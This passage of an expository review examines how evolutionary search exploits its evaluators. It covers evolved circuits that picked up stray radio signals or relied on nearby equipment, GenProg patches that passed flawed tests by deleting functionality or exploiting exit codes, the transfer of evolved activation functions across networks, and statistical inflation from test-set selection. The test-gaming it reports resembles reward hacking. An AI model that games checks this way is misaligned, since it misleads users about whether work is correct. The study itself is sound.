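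fitness = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a scaling constant. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards a steady frequency over 20 samples, which together took about 2 milliseconds. Outputs at or below 60 Hz scored only the value of a, so that a circuit could not earn points for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

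Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were stable long enough to look like oscillation during the 2-millisecond test. The designers had anticipated a different outside signal, which the 60 Hz limit blocked, but the limit did not block these radio signals.

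Other circuits depended on the equipment around them in ways that were harder to detect. Some used the oscilloscope that was there to check them as an electrical path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

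### How many evolved repairs were correct

Automated program repair is the only field here with counts as well as anecdotes. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, at a cost of $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined GenProg's published patches, along with patches from two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch "plausible" if the repaired program gave the right output on every test used to select it, then checked whether the plausible patches had fixed the bug.

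| System | Search method | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | Random | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | Deterministic | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

About 73% of GenProg's patches failed tests that they had supposedly passed, mainly because of flaws in the code that ran the tests. A program returns an exit code when it finishes, and zero normally means that it ran without an error. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only for a zero and did not check the image. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted were wrong.

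The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore change how the script testing it behaved. GenProg also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch that damaged PHP badly enough to crash the script could count as a success.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 105 were still wrong, and they passed because the test suites were missing tests. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to deleting a piece of the program or making it return or exit early. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. Some patches to libtiff removed a faulty safety check, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code. To show how simple a system could produce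 such patches, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. In Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes about GenProg, by contrast, better tests eventually led to working repairs.

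There are two likely reasons. First, GenProg often could not express a correct patch. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only three of those. Second, the score gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs caused a single test to fail, so the original program was already one point short of a perfect score, and there were no intermediate scores to reward partial progress.

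Some of these researchers had also developed competing repair systems, so they had an interest in the result. However, they supplied a failing test for every patch they called incorrect, which lets others check the verdicts. The figure of 2 out of 105 is harsh in one respect, because by the researchers' own count, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, so there was no fault to repair.

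Smith, Barr and colleagues, who included GenProg developer Claire Le Goues, made a second measurement in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated mostly by software that analysed a correct solution. GenProg used one set to find a patch and the researchers used the other to judge it, so the first served as a selection set and the second as a held-out test set.

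GenProg found patches for 466 of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Each patch had to pass all the tests available during the repair. On the held-out tests, the median patch passed 75%, and the average was 68.7%. Patches selected with more of the instructor's tests did better. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one.

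One of the programs was supposed to return the median of three numbers. The student's version returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg searched for a repair using the six software-generated tests. One patch included a new rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first and no earlier rule applies.

| Input | Correct answer | Student's version | Patched version | Role of the test |
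|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | No answer | 1 | Selection |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | No answer | 6 | Held out |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | Held out |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | Held out |

Only one of the six selection tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the answer, so the patch passed all six. It passed five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the program it was meant to repair.

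With a different random seed, GenProg produced a patch that returned the third number only after ruling out the other two. This patch gives the right answer for every input. Smith and colleagues say it still contains incorrect equality checks, but these don't affect the result, because when two of the three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median. Both patches had perfect scores on the selection tests, so the search could not distinguish the correct one.

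The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, though not the tests themselves, and their final versions also failed some of the held-out tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the repair tools. Other kinds of search also overfit. RSRepair's random search also produced mostly wrong patches, and *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) found overfitting in systems that derive repairs by analysing what the code means. All these methods accept a program because it passes a limited set of tests.

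More tests help only if they cover behaviour the existing tests miss and the search can find a correct solution. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) added automatically generated tests to the repair of 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests changed some patches but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

GenProg's developers now make a more modest claim for it. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its main contribution as an "existence proof" that a computer can generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. A few correct patches are enough to support that claim, but not the original impression that GenProg could fix half the bugs it was given.

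### Regularities that the task did not require

The exploits in this section relied on some regularity in the evaluator that was easy to use and that the intended solution did not need. A network that recognises poison scores just as well when the objects come in random order, and a true oscillator keeps its frequency when the nearby computers are off. Researchers can therefore check for such exploits by changing something that should be irrelevant to the task and seeing whether the score falls. This works only for regularities that somebody thinks to change, and people could easily overlook one like the soldering iron.

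A pointwise activation function cannot tamper with its evaluator, so its closest parallel here is the repair of the median program, where the faulty patch just fitted the few examples it had to pass. But the failure rates from program repair do not apply to activation functions, because the student programs had six to ten tests in each set, whereas an image benchmark has thousands. A formula is therefore much less likely to gain a large advantage from a few coincidences.

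## Do activation functions found by a genetic search hold up beyond the benchmark that selected them?

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups used evolutionary search to find new activation functions. Their best functions often still beat ReLU on another network or dataset, but usually by about a percentage point or less. Some functions that beat ReLU on one network did worse than ReLU on the next, or the next network failed to train with them at all.

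### What a pointwise function can exploit

A pointwise function takes only one number at a time as input, so it cannot read the correct labels or change the scoring code. It also always returns the same output for the same input, so unlike Ofria's digital organisms, it cannot respond differently during a test.

A formula is also too short to store many of the labels used to select it. Bingham, Macke and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions*, searched a space of about 41 billion formulas. Specifying one of them takes about 35 bits, because 2³⁵ is about 34 billion. They selected formulas using 5,000 images, each labelled with one of ten classes, and those labels hold about 5,000 × log₂10 ≈ 16,600 bits. The search might still find a formula that happens to suit those images.

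That leaves luck and specialisation as the likely causes of a misleading score, although the argument has two weak points. One is that a formula can return an undefined value, which seems to be how Feldt's brake programs earned their perfect scores. In image classification, undefined outputs usually make the program pick the same class for every image, which gives only 10% accuracy when there are ten equally common classes. But a search that discards candidates only when their error exceeds a limit could keep one whose error is undefined.

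The other weak point is that the function sits inside a network that does learn from labels. A formula twice as steep as ReLU passes on larger signals and gradients, so it can act somewhat like a higher learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). If the learning rate is too low, the steeper formula may score higher for that reason alone. This counts as specialisation to the training settings, since the network does classify better under them.

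If the argument is right, a misleading winner should have a plausible score but lose its lead when someone retrains the network or changes the images or setting. The winners below fit this pattern, and none beat the best standard functions by more than a few points. By contrast, the functions that overfitted in Vitvitskyi and colleagues' search were not pointwise.

### How Basirat and Roth's winners did on a second network

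Basirat and Roth started their search from eleven formulas, including two of their own design, ELiSH and HardELiSH. ELiSH uses Swish for positive inputs and multiplies ELU by the sigmoid for negative ones:

ELiSH(x) = x/(1 + e^−x) if x ≥ 0

ELiSH(x) = (e^x − 1)/(1 + e^−x) if x < 0

HardELiSH replaces the sigmoid with a straight-line approximation.

To save computing time, the researchers ran the search on small versions of ResNet, with 38 layers for CIFAR-10 and 20 for two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They then trained a 56-layer ResNet and VGG-16 with the best functions. The final accuracies appear to come from the test images that had already guided the search.

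| Function | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-56 | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardELiSH (x < 0), Swish (x ≥ 0) | 57.53% | 51.48% | Not listed | Not listed |
| ELiSH | 57.34% | 52.30% | 74.65% | 70.70% |
| Swish | 57.07% | 52.19% | 73.98% | 71.23% |
| ReLU | 57.27% | 51.70% | 73.31% | 70.74% |

The function in the top row won on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-56. For positive inputs, its published formula takes the smaller of ELU and Swish. That is always Swish, because Swish multiplies x by a fraction while ELU returns x itself. The function beat ReLU by 0.26 points on ResNet-56 but was 0.22 points behind it on VGG-16.

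ELiSH's rank varied more on CIFAR-100. It came first on ResNet-56, 1.34 points ahead of ReLU, but on VGG-16 it was slightly behind ReLU and about half a point behind Swish and ELU. On Tiny ImageNet, it came second on ResNet-56 and first on VGG-16.

In four of the six combinations of network and dataset, the best function was ELiSH or HardELiSH. ELiSH was one of the formulas the search started with, so we can learn little about evolution from its success. Bingham (2023) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* that the evolved functions did not outperform ELiSH and HardELiSH. That is slightly too harsh, since evolved functions came first in the other two cases, though only by 0.19 and 0.02 points.

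What the move to VGG-16 can reveal is easier to see if we write a function's measured accuracy as a sum:

measured accuracy = Q(f) + S(f, network) + L(f, images) + noise

Here Q is the general quality of function f, S is any extra advantage it has on a particular network, L is its luck with a particular set of test images, and the noise comes from randomness in training. Moving from ResNet-56 to VGG-16 changes S and the noise but not L, because the test images are the same. For example, if ELiSH happens to help with 50 unusual photographs in the CIFAR-100 test set, it may well help with the same 50 in VGG-16.

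A lead that survives the move to another network could therefore still come from luck with the images. The sum is a simplification, because that luck can also depend on the network, so a lead that disappears is harder to interpret. Basirat and Roth report one accuracy for each function and no spread across runs, so readers cannot distinguish specialisation from noise in their tables.

### A second search with simpler ingredients

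In a 2019 follow-up, *Learning Task-specific Activation Functions using Genetic Programming*, Basirat and Roth removed Swish, ELiSH, HardELiSH and the sine function from the starting formulas. They evolved 30 candidates for 18 generations and scored each by its accuracy on what they call "an independent test set". Because these scores guided the search, the set was not independent of it, though it may have been independent of the training images.

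For CIFAR-10, the follow-up gives each function's accuracy on the 20-layer network used in the search and on the two larger networks. Some of the evolved formulas contain redundant parts, so this table shows simplified versions.

| Output when x < 0 | Output when x ≥ 0 | ResNet-20 (search) | ResNet-56 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + e^x) × (e^x − 1) | x | 79.24% | 92.38% | 93.32% |
| ln(1 + e^x) × (e^x − 1) | 1.05x | 78.46% | 92.27% | 93.18% |
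| 1.76 × (e^x − 1)/(1 + e^−x) | x | 78.39% | 92.87% | 93.14% |
| ln(1 + e^x) × (e^x − 1) | x × min(1, (x + 1)/2) | 77.72% | 93.00% | 93.43% |
| ln(1 + e^x) × (e^x − 1) | x/(1 + e^−x) | 77.08% | 92.66% | 92.89% |
| Swish | Swish | 78.51% | 92.83% | 93.00% |
| ReLU | ReLU | 71.98% | 92.43% | 93.00% |

The search found sensible shapes. The negative half of the function in the third row is ELiSH's negative half multiplied by 1.76, so evolution rediscovered a formula that the search's designers had removed. The search also beat random search on the 20-layer network, where the best random function reached 76.03%, but Swish reached 78.51% there without any search.

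Scores on the 20-layer network poorly predicted those on the larger ResNet-56, where the two best functions became the two worst of the five and the fourth-best became the best. The search's winner beat ReLU by more than seven points on the smaller network but trailed it by 0.05 points on ResNet-56. A ResNet-20 can exceed 90% on CIFAR-10 with full training, so scores in the seventies suggest that the search trained its networks only briefly. Short trials favour functions that learn quickly, and ReLU may have needed more time. On VGG-16, four of the five evolved functions beat ReLU, but by less than half a point.

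The CIFAR-100 results happen to include a test of how much such differences mean. One evolved function multiplies ReLU by another function for negative inputs and uses SeLU for positive ones. ReLU is zero for negative inputs and SeLU is about 1.05x for positive inputs, so the evolved function is ReLU multiplied by about 1.05. Another evolved function is 2.05 × ReLU. A network can represent exactly the same classifiers with ReLU or either scaled version, because the next layer can divide its weights by the constant.

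| Function | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73.31% | 70.74% |
| 1.05 × ReLU | 73.12% | 71.36% |
| 2.05 × ReLU | 73.81% | 70.95% |
| Best evolved function on ResNet-56 | 73.84% | 70.22% |

On VGG-16, 1.05 × ReLU had the highest accuracy of the nine functions tested, 0.62 points above ReLU. A 5% change in slope can affect training a little, but much of that gap is probably chance. The evolved function that did best on ResNet-56 beat ReLU by 0.53 points on that network and trailed it by 0.52 on VGG-16. Both differences are smaller than the gap between ReLU and 1.05 × ReLU, so these results don't establish that the evolved function is better than ReLU on ResNet-56 or that it is specialised to that network.

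### Keeping the test images out of the search

Bingham and colleagues used a stricter design. They divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for selection, and did not use the 10,000 test images until the search was over.

The researchers represented each formula as a tree of operations. The smallest trees apply two one-input operations to x and combine the results, as in tanh(x) × min(x, 0). With 24 one-input operations and six ways of combining them, there are 24 × 24 × 6 = 3,456 such trees, and the researchers tested them all. The larger trees join three of these units, so there are 3,456³, or about 41 billion. The researchers explored this larger space by random search and by evolving a population of 50 candidates for ten generations.

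The search scored each candidate by substituting it for every ReLU in a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, and training the network for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. The search had two versions, which differed in how strongly they favoured good candidates. One chose parents with a probability proportional to e^accuracy, so a candidate with 90% accuracy was only e^0.9/e^0.1 ≈ 2.2 times as likely to become a parent as one with 10%. The other used the network's loss, an error measure with no upper limit, and penalised poor candidates much more heavily.

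They then took the top three functions from each search, retrained the network from scratch five times for 200 epochs, and reported the median test accuracy. They also trained the same network with these functions on CIFAR-100, without a new search. Bingham's thesis lists the results.

| Source of the three functions | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, scored by loss | 94.1%, 10.0%, 93.9% | 73.9%, 1.0%, 74.1% |
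| Evolution, scored by accuracy | 10.0%, 93.5%, 92.5% | 1.0%, 72.5%, 72.3% |
| Random search | 93.8%, 93.3%, 93.9% | 73.9%, 72.1%, 73.2% |
| All 3,456 small trees | 94.0%, 94.1%, 94.0% | 74.5%, 74.3%, 74.2% |
| ReLU | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Swish | 93.8% | 71.1% |

Two of the six evolved winners had median accuracy no better than guessing after full training, so at least three of the five runs for each must have failed. Each had achieved one of the highest validation accuracies in its search. A third evolved function often failed to finish training because its formula goes to infinity at a point just below zero.

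The two functions that ended at chance are mathematically well behaved, returning zero for positive inputs and following a smooth curve for negative ones. One may have failed because of numerical overflow. Its formula multiplies e^x by zero whenever x is positive, and in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, e^x overflows to infinity once x exceeds about 88. Infinity times zero is undefined. Bingham and colleagues suggest that the other function was too sensitive to the initial weights or could not cope with the different learning-rate schedule of the longer runs. Its high score would be luck under the first explanation and specialisation to short trials under the second. The full runs changed both the seed and the schedule, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

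These failures also fit the argument about what a pointwise function can exploit, because undefined values, if they arose, ruined the candidate's score rather than raising it.

The gains on CIFAR-10 were tiny. The best evolved function reached 94.1% against ReLU's 94.0%, a difference of about ten test images. The gains on CIFAR-100 were larger, and the researchers checked them with repeated runs. The best evolved function averaged 74.0% over 15 runs, compared with 73.2% for ReLU over 50 runs. Such a difference would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.00003. The best small tree, arctan(x) × min(x, 0), averaged 74.2% over 50 runs.

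CIFAR-100 contains different images and classes, so luck with the 5,000 CIFAR-10 selection images cannot explain these leads. However, the researchers repeated the measurement only for the function with the highest CIFAR-100 median in each group of three, which is itself a small selection step. In the repeats, which used new seeds, the evolved function scored 0.1 points below its original median and the small tree 0.3 points below, so most of the lead remained.

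The repeats also showed that a median can hide runs in which training stalls. Swish had a median of 71.1% over five runs, but its average over 25 runs was 49.6% because training sometimes stalled.

Bingham and colleagues tested tanh(x) × min(x, 0), the best of the small trees on CIFAR-10, in WRN-40-4, a deeper and narrower relative of the original network. Trained on CIFAR-100, the network reached 72.1% accuracy with this function, compared with 71.0% with ReLU and 71.1% with Swish. A new search of about 1,900 small trees on this network and dataset found a function that reached 72.6%. The first function's advantage therefore carried over, and specialising to the new task added half a point. Both functions came from systematic testing of small trees rather than evolution, so this is only indirect evidence about evolved functions.

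### Leads that disappeared on other networks

The clearest evidence of specialisation comes from PANGAEA, a later search described in Bingham's thesis. Its formulas can contain up to three adjustable constants, α, β and γ. Evolution chooses the formula, and ordinary training then tunes the constants separately for different parts of the network. PANGAEA ran separately on three networks and scored 1,000 functions on each. All three runs used CIFAR-100, with the same split into 45,000 training, 5,000 selection and 10,000 test images.

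The search trained each candidate function for 100 epochs. To weed out functions that had scored well by chance, Bingham then retrained the top ten twice for 200 epochs and ranked them by average validation accuracy. Bingham evaluated the best three on the test set, averaging each result over ten runs.

WRN-10-4 is a wide network with ten layers. ResNet-v1-56 and ResNet-v2-56 each have 56 layers but place their activation functions differently, so signals on the shortcut connections pass through them only in ResNet-v1-56. In the table, σ is the sigmoid, and Softplus is ln(1 + e^x), a smooth approximation of ReLU.

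| Function | Network used for selection | WRN-10-4 | ResNet-v1-56 | ResNet-v2-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(σ(αx)) × β arcsinh(x) | WRN-10-4 | 73.20% | 18.63% | 45.88% |
| αx − β log(σ(γx)) | ResNet-v1-56 | 70.28% | 71.01% | 74.35% |
| Softplus(ELU(x)) | ResNet-v2-56 | 71.36% | 69.96% | 75.61% |
| log(σ(x)) | Chosen for all three | 72.33% | 69.58% | 75.53% |
| Softplus | Hand-designed | 72.27% | 69.71% | 75.46% |
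| ELiSH | Hand-designed | 1.00% | 1.00% | 75.20% |
| ReLU | Hand-designed | 71.46% | 69.64% | 74.39% |

Each specialised winner beat ReLU on its own network by 1.2 to 1.8 points. These leads are real, since the test images were not used in selection and the networks had new seeds, but most of them disappeared on the other networks. The ResNet-v1-56 winner trailed ReLU by more than a point on WRN-10-4. The WRN-10-4 winner collapsed on both deeper networks, where its results varied by 20 to 30 points between runs.

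The function's shape may explain this. For large negative inputs, log(σ(x)) is close to x, and arcsinh(x) grows slowly in magnitude, so their product grows faster than the input. With the constants set to 1, an input of −10 gives an output of about 30, and −100 gives about 530. A ten-layer network may work despite this growth, but in a 56-layer network the signals pass through many more layers where they can grow too large.

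Factors other than depth also mattered. Bingham's specialised functions still beat ReLU on two larger versions of the same designs, WRN-16-8 and the 110-layer ResNet-v2, but the thesis does not claim the same for the 110-layer ResNet-v1.

Bingham also looked for functions that worked on all three networks, by pooling the top ten from each search and comparing their validation accuracy on every network. One of the three chosen functions was log(σ(x)). It clearly beat ReLU on two networks and roughly matched it on the third, but it is an old function in disguise:

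log(σ(x)) = −ln(1 + e^−x) = −Softplus(−x)

Because log(σ(x)) equals −Softplus(−x), a network can cancel both minus signs by reversing the signs of its weights, so the two functions should perform equally well. Their measured accuracies differ by at most 0.13 points on any of the three networks. Averages over ten runs therefore seem precise enough to detect half-point differences, unlike Basirat and Roth's single figures. The search's best function for ResNet-v2-56 scored only 0.15 points higher than Softplus, a difference that was not statistically significant.

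The same table reports a better test of ELiSH than the one its designers, Basirat and Roth, ran. They used a ResNet-56 of the v2 type. On that type of network in the table, ELiSH still beat ReLU, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.34, and its lead over Swish shrank from 0.67 points to 0.12, well within the spread between runs. The training settings were different, so this is not an exact replication. On the table's other two networks, every run with ELiSH ended at chance accuracy.

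### Searches on other kinds of tasks

In *Evolution of Activation Functions*, Nader and Azar (2021) ran their search on ten tasks, each with its own network. Three tasks involved classifying images, four classifying other data, and three predicting a number. Each search evolved 100 candidates for 50 generations. They averaged the results of the best three functions over 30 runs, compared them with ReLU, ELU and SeLU, and described the results as favourable. Thirty runs give good protection against lucky seeds, but repeating the search on ten tasks mainly tests the search method, because each task gets its own winners.

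Nader and Azar's candidates also carried a second gene, which chose one of eleven ways to set the network's initial weights. They included it because an activation function's performance may depend heavily on those weights. Their search therefore selected each function together with an initialization scheme, and the function might do worse with a different scheme. The other searches fixed the scheme in advance, so they would not have revealed any advantage that depended on it.

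Li, Geng and colleagues (*GAAF*, 2022) searched for functions for binary neural networks, which save memory and power by reducing weights and inputs to +1 or −1. This rounding loses information, but applying an extra function just before it can preserve more. Their larger search space contained about 28 million formulas. They trained each candidate on CIFAR-10 for at most 15 epochs, and discarded it after the first if its accuracy was below a threshold.

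The fitness score was "validation accuracy", but CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, and the description of the fitness measure omits which images were used. The usual test images may therefore have guided the search. Li and colleagues report that most of their 15 new functions improved accuracy on other datasets and networks, by up to 2.54% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Luck with CIFAR-10 images cannot explain a gain on ImageNet, but 2.54% was the largest of several gains, so a typical function improved accuracy by less.

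### How well rankings agree across networks

All these transfer tests follow only a few winning functions, so it is hard to tell how often a function that works well on one network also works well on another. Bingham and Miikkulainen (2023), in *Efficient Activation Function Optimization through Surrogate Modeling*, collected much broader data by training three networks with each of 2,913 activation functions. Two of the networks, a plain convolutional network and ResNet-56, used CIFAR-10. The third, a small vision transformer called MobileViTv2, used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

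Most functions failed to train at all. Because many functions are bad everywhere, accuracy would correlate somewhat across networks even if the good functions ranked differently on each. For someone choosing a replacement for ReLU, it matters more whether the results agree for the best functions. Bingham and Miikkulainen's scatter plots show each function's accuracy on two of the tasks. Among the functions that did well on both, accuracy on one task tended to rise with accuracy on the other. But each plot also has clusters of functions that succeeded on one task and did badly on the other.

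The plots suggest that success on one network is useful evidence of success on another, but no guarantee. Only the comparison between the two CIFAR-10 networks isolates the effect of the network, because the transformer also used different images. The transformer's accuracies come from single runs, so some of the differences between its results and those of the other networks must be noise.

Bingham and Miikkulainen also used these data to compare search methods, and ran each search 100 times. Each run used the same stored accuracies instead of training new networks. The runs are therefore reliable evidence of which search method finds high scores, but a function whose stored score was high by luck would have looked equally good in all 100.

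A further experiment took nine functions from searches on smaller tasks and used them to train ResNet-50, a network new to the searches, on ImageNet. Eight of the nine beat ReLU's accuracy of 76.60%, and the best reached 77.76%. Instead of evolution, the searches used a program that predicts a function's accuracy from its properties, but the functions were pointwise formulas of a similar kind. Three came from a search that had already used ImageNet. The other six came from searches on CIFAR-100, and five of those beat ReLU on ImageNet, which had played no part in choosing them.

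The result is less impressive because ReLU was the only standard function in that comparison. The second-best function, with 77.71%, was Swish divided by 1.05, so ordinary Swish might have done about as well. Another of the nine, Swish with its input multiplied by −2, reached only 76.64%, although the previous layer's weights could undo that change. Both functions are equivalent to Swish after rescaling, yet their scores differed by more than a percentage point. This suggests that part of a function's score depends on how well its scale suits the initial weights and learning rate.

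None of these transfer tests isolates how much of a function's score came from luck with the images used to select it. That would require testing the function in the original network on new photographs of the same classes. Basirat and Roth scored their winners only on the standard benchmark images. Bingham and colleagues came closest with an untouched CIFAR-10 test set, on which the best evolved function beat ReLU by 0.1 points.

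## How far can selection on one test set inflate a score?

The transfer tests could not measure how much of an evolved function's score came from luck, but we can calculate how much to expect. If a search scores a few hundred equally good functions on the same 10,000 images, the winner's score should overstate its true accuracy by about half a percentage point. Many of the gains over ReLU reported in activation searches are no larger than that. The size of the overstatement depends on how many candidates the search tries, how often their networks make the same mistakes and how much the candidates differ in true accuracy.

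### The luck in a single score

Suppose a network labels 93% of all photographs of a certain kind correctly. On a test set of 10,000 such photographs it will get about 9,300 right, but some test sets happen to contain more easy pictures than others. To find the typical size of this variation, count 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the true accuracy, the average squared distance of these values from p is

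p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is the variance for one image. The variances of independent images add up, so n images have a total variance of np(1 − p). The square root of that total is the typical error in the number of correct labels, and dividing by n gives the typical error in the accuracy:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.93 × 0.07/10,000) ≈ 0.0026

That is 0.26 percentage points, or about 26 images. On roughly two thirds of test sets, the network would score within 0.26 points of its true accuracy. The score would be too high about as often as too low, so a single score is right on average.

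### The best of many scores

A search keeps the highest score, and the highest score is not right on average. Basirat and Roth's 40 candidates and eight generations allow at most 320 scores. Suppose all 320 networks had a true accuracy of exactly 93% and made their errors independently. Their scores would form a bell curve around 93%. A single score has a chance of about 1 in 320 of landing more than 2.7 standard errors above the middle, so about one of the 320 should do so. The best score sometimes lands well beyond that point, and on average it is 2.9 standard errors too high:

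2.9 × 0.255 ≈ 0.74 points

The winner would score about 93.7% without being better than anything else in the search.

| Equally good candidates | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Overstatement at 93% on 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.39 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.55 points |
| 320 | 2.90 | 0.74 points |
| 3,456 | 3.58 | 0.91 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.98 points |

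Most of the inflation comes early. Going from 40 candidates to 320 takes eight times as much computing but adds only 0.19 points to the score by luck. Test set size matters more, because using a quarter as many images doubles every figure in the last column.

We can check the table against real networks using results from *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021). Picard trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different random seeds, so the candidates differed only by chance. Their accuracies averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. From the table, we would expect the best to be 3.85 × 0.23 ≈ 0.89 points above average, and it was 0.81 points above. With longer training and 500 seeds, the expected gap was 0.61 points and the actual gap was 0.71.

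A search can choose well even when the winning score is inflated. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call the gap between a winner's score on the selection data and its score on fresh data "meta-overfitting", and point out that a search uses the scores mainly to rank candidates. If every score is equally noisy, the highest scorer is still the best choice. Inflation does harm when someone treats the winning score as an estimate of accuracy, or the winner's lead as proof of an improvement.

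### Networks that make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.74 points assumes independent errors, but networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same pictures. Each network's luck then has a part that it shares with all the others and a part of its own. If r is the correlation between two networks' errors, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance and the network's own part for 1 − r. The shared part makes the test set easier or harder for everyone, so it cannot help one candidate overtake another. Only the rest contributes to the winner's curse:

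overstatement = 2.9 × standard error × √(1 − r)

With r = 0.75 the square root is 0.5, which halves the overstatement to 0.37 points.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how alike real networks are. They compared 66 well-known ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. Independent errors would have produced agreement on 62% of images, and the actual average was 85%. For networks of similar accuracy, the correlation is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess:

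r = (0.85 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.6

They also examined networks from DARTS, a program that searches for network designs on CIFAR-10. The 20 highest-scoring designs averaged 96.9% accuracy and agreed on 97.6% of images, compared with the 94.0% expected by chance. That again gives an r of about 0.6.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides a third estimate. It reports results from 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, with identical settings apart from the seed. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, compared with the 0.23 expected if errors were independent, which implies an r of about 0.58.

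Jordan's results also show why the correlation is so high. Most images are easy for every network or hard for every network, and only the borderline ones change from run to run. In one pair of borderline images, 36.2% of the networks labelled the first correctly and 60.7% labelled the second correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks should have labelled both correctly, and 21.83% did. The variation between runs is about what we would see if each network had an independent 50% chance of correctly labelling each of 840 of the 10,000 images, and every network gave the same answers for the rest.

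None of these measurements compared networks with different activation functions, but 0.6 is a reasonable estimate for such networks too, because it fits both networks with different designs and networks that differ only in their seed. Using 0.6 reduces the overstatement for 320 candidates from 0.74 points to about 0.47.

An inflation of half a point is enough to cast doubt on many small gains. In Basirat and Roth's follow-up, for example, no evolved function beat ReLU by that much on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. Luck explains far less of the progress within Bingham and colleagues' search, where the best validation accuracy rose 1.7 points, from 92.2% in the first generation to 93.9% in the tenth. They used 5,000 selection images, which gave a larger standard error of about 0.34 points, but the best of 500 equally good candidates would still have scored only about 0.65 points too high.

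### How much of a measured lead is real

Candidates are rarely all equally good, and the more they differ, the less luck decides the winner. Let T be a candidate's true lead over the average candidate and E its luck, so that its measured lead is T + E. The task is to guess T from the measured lead by multiplying it by some fraction b. The error of that guess is

T − b(T + E) = (1 − b)T − bE

Call the variance of the true leads V and the variance of the luck W. Luck has nothing to do with quality, so the average squared error is

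(1 − b)²V + b²W = V − 2bV + b²(V + W)

This is a parabola in b, and its lowest point is at b = V/(V + W). Statisticians call this fraction the reliability of the score. It gives the shrinkage formula:

expected true advantage = reliability × measured advantage

For example, suppose that true accuracies vary between functions with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, and that luck adds a standard deviation of 0.16 points (the earlier 0.26, corrected for shared errors). The variances are 0.0144 and 0.0256, which sum to 0.04, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √0.04 = 0.2 points and a reliability of 0.0144/0.04 = 0.36. The best of 320 functions should beat the average by 2.9 × 0.2 = 0.58 points, of which 0.36 × 0.58 ≈ 0.21 points are real.

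| Spread of true accuracy | Reliability | Measured lead of the best of 320 | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0.46 points | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.12 points | 0.36 | 0.58 points | 0.21 | 0.37 |
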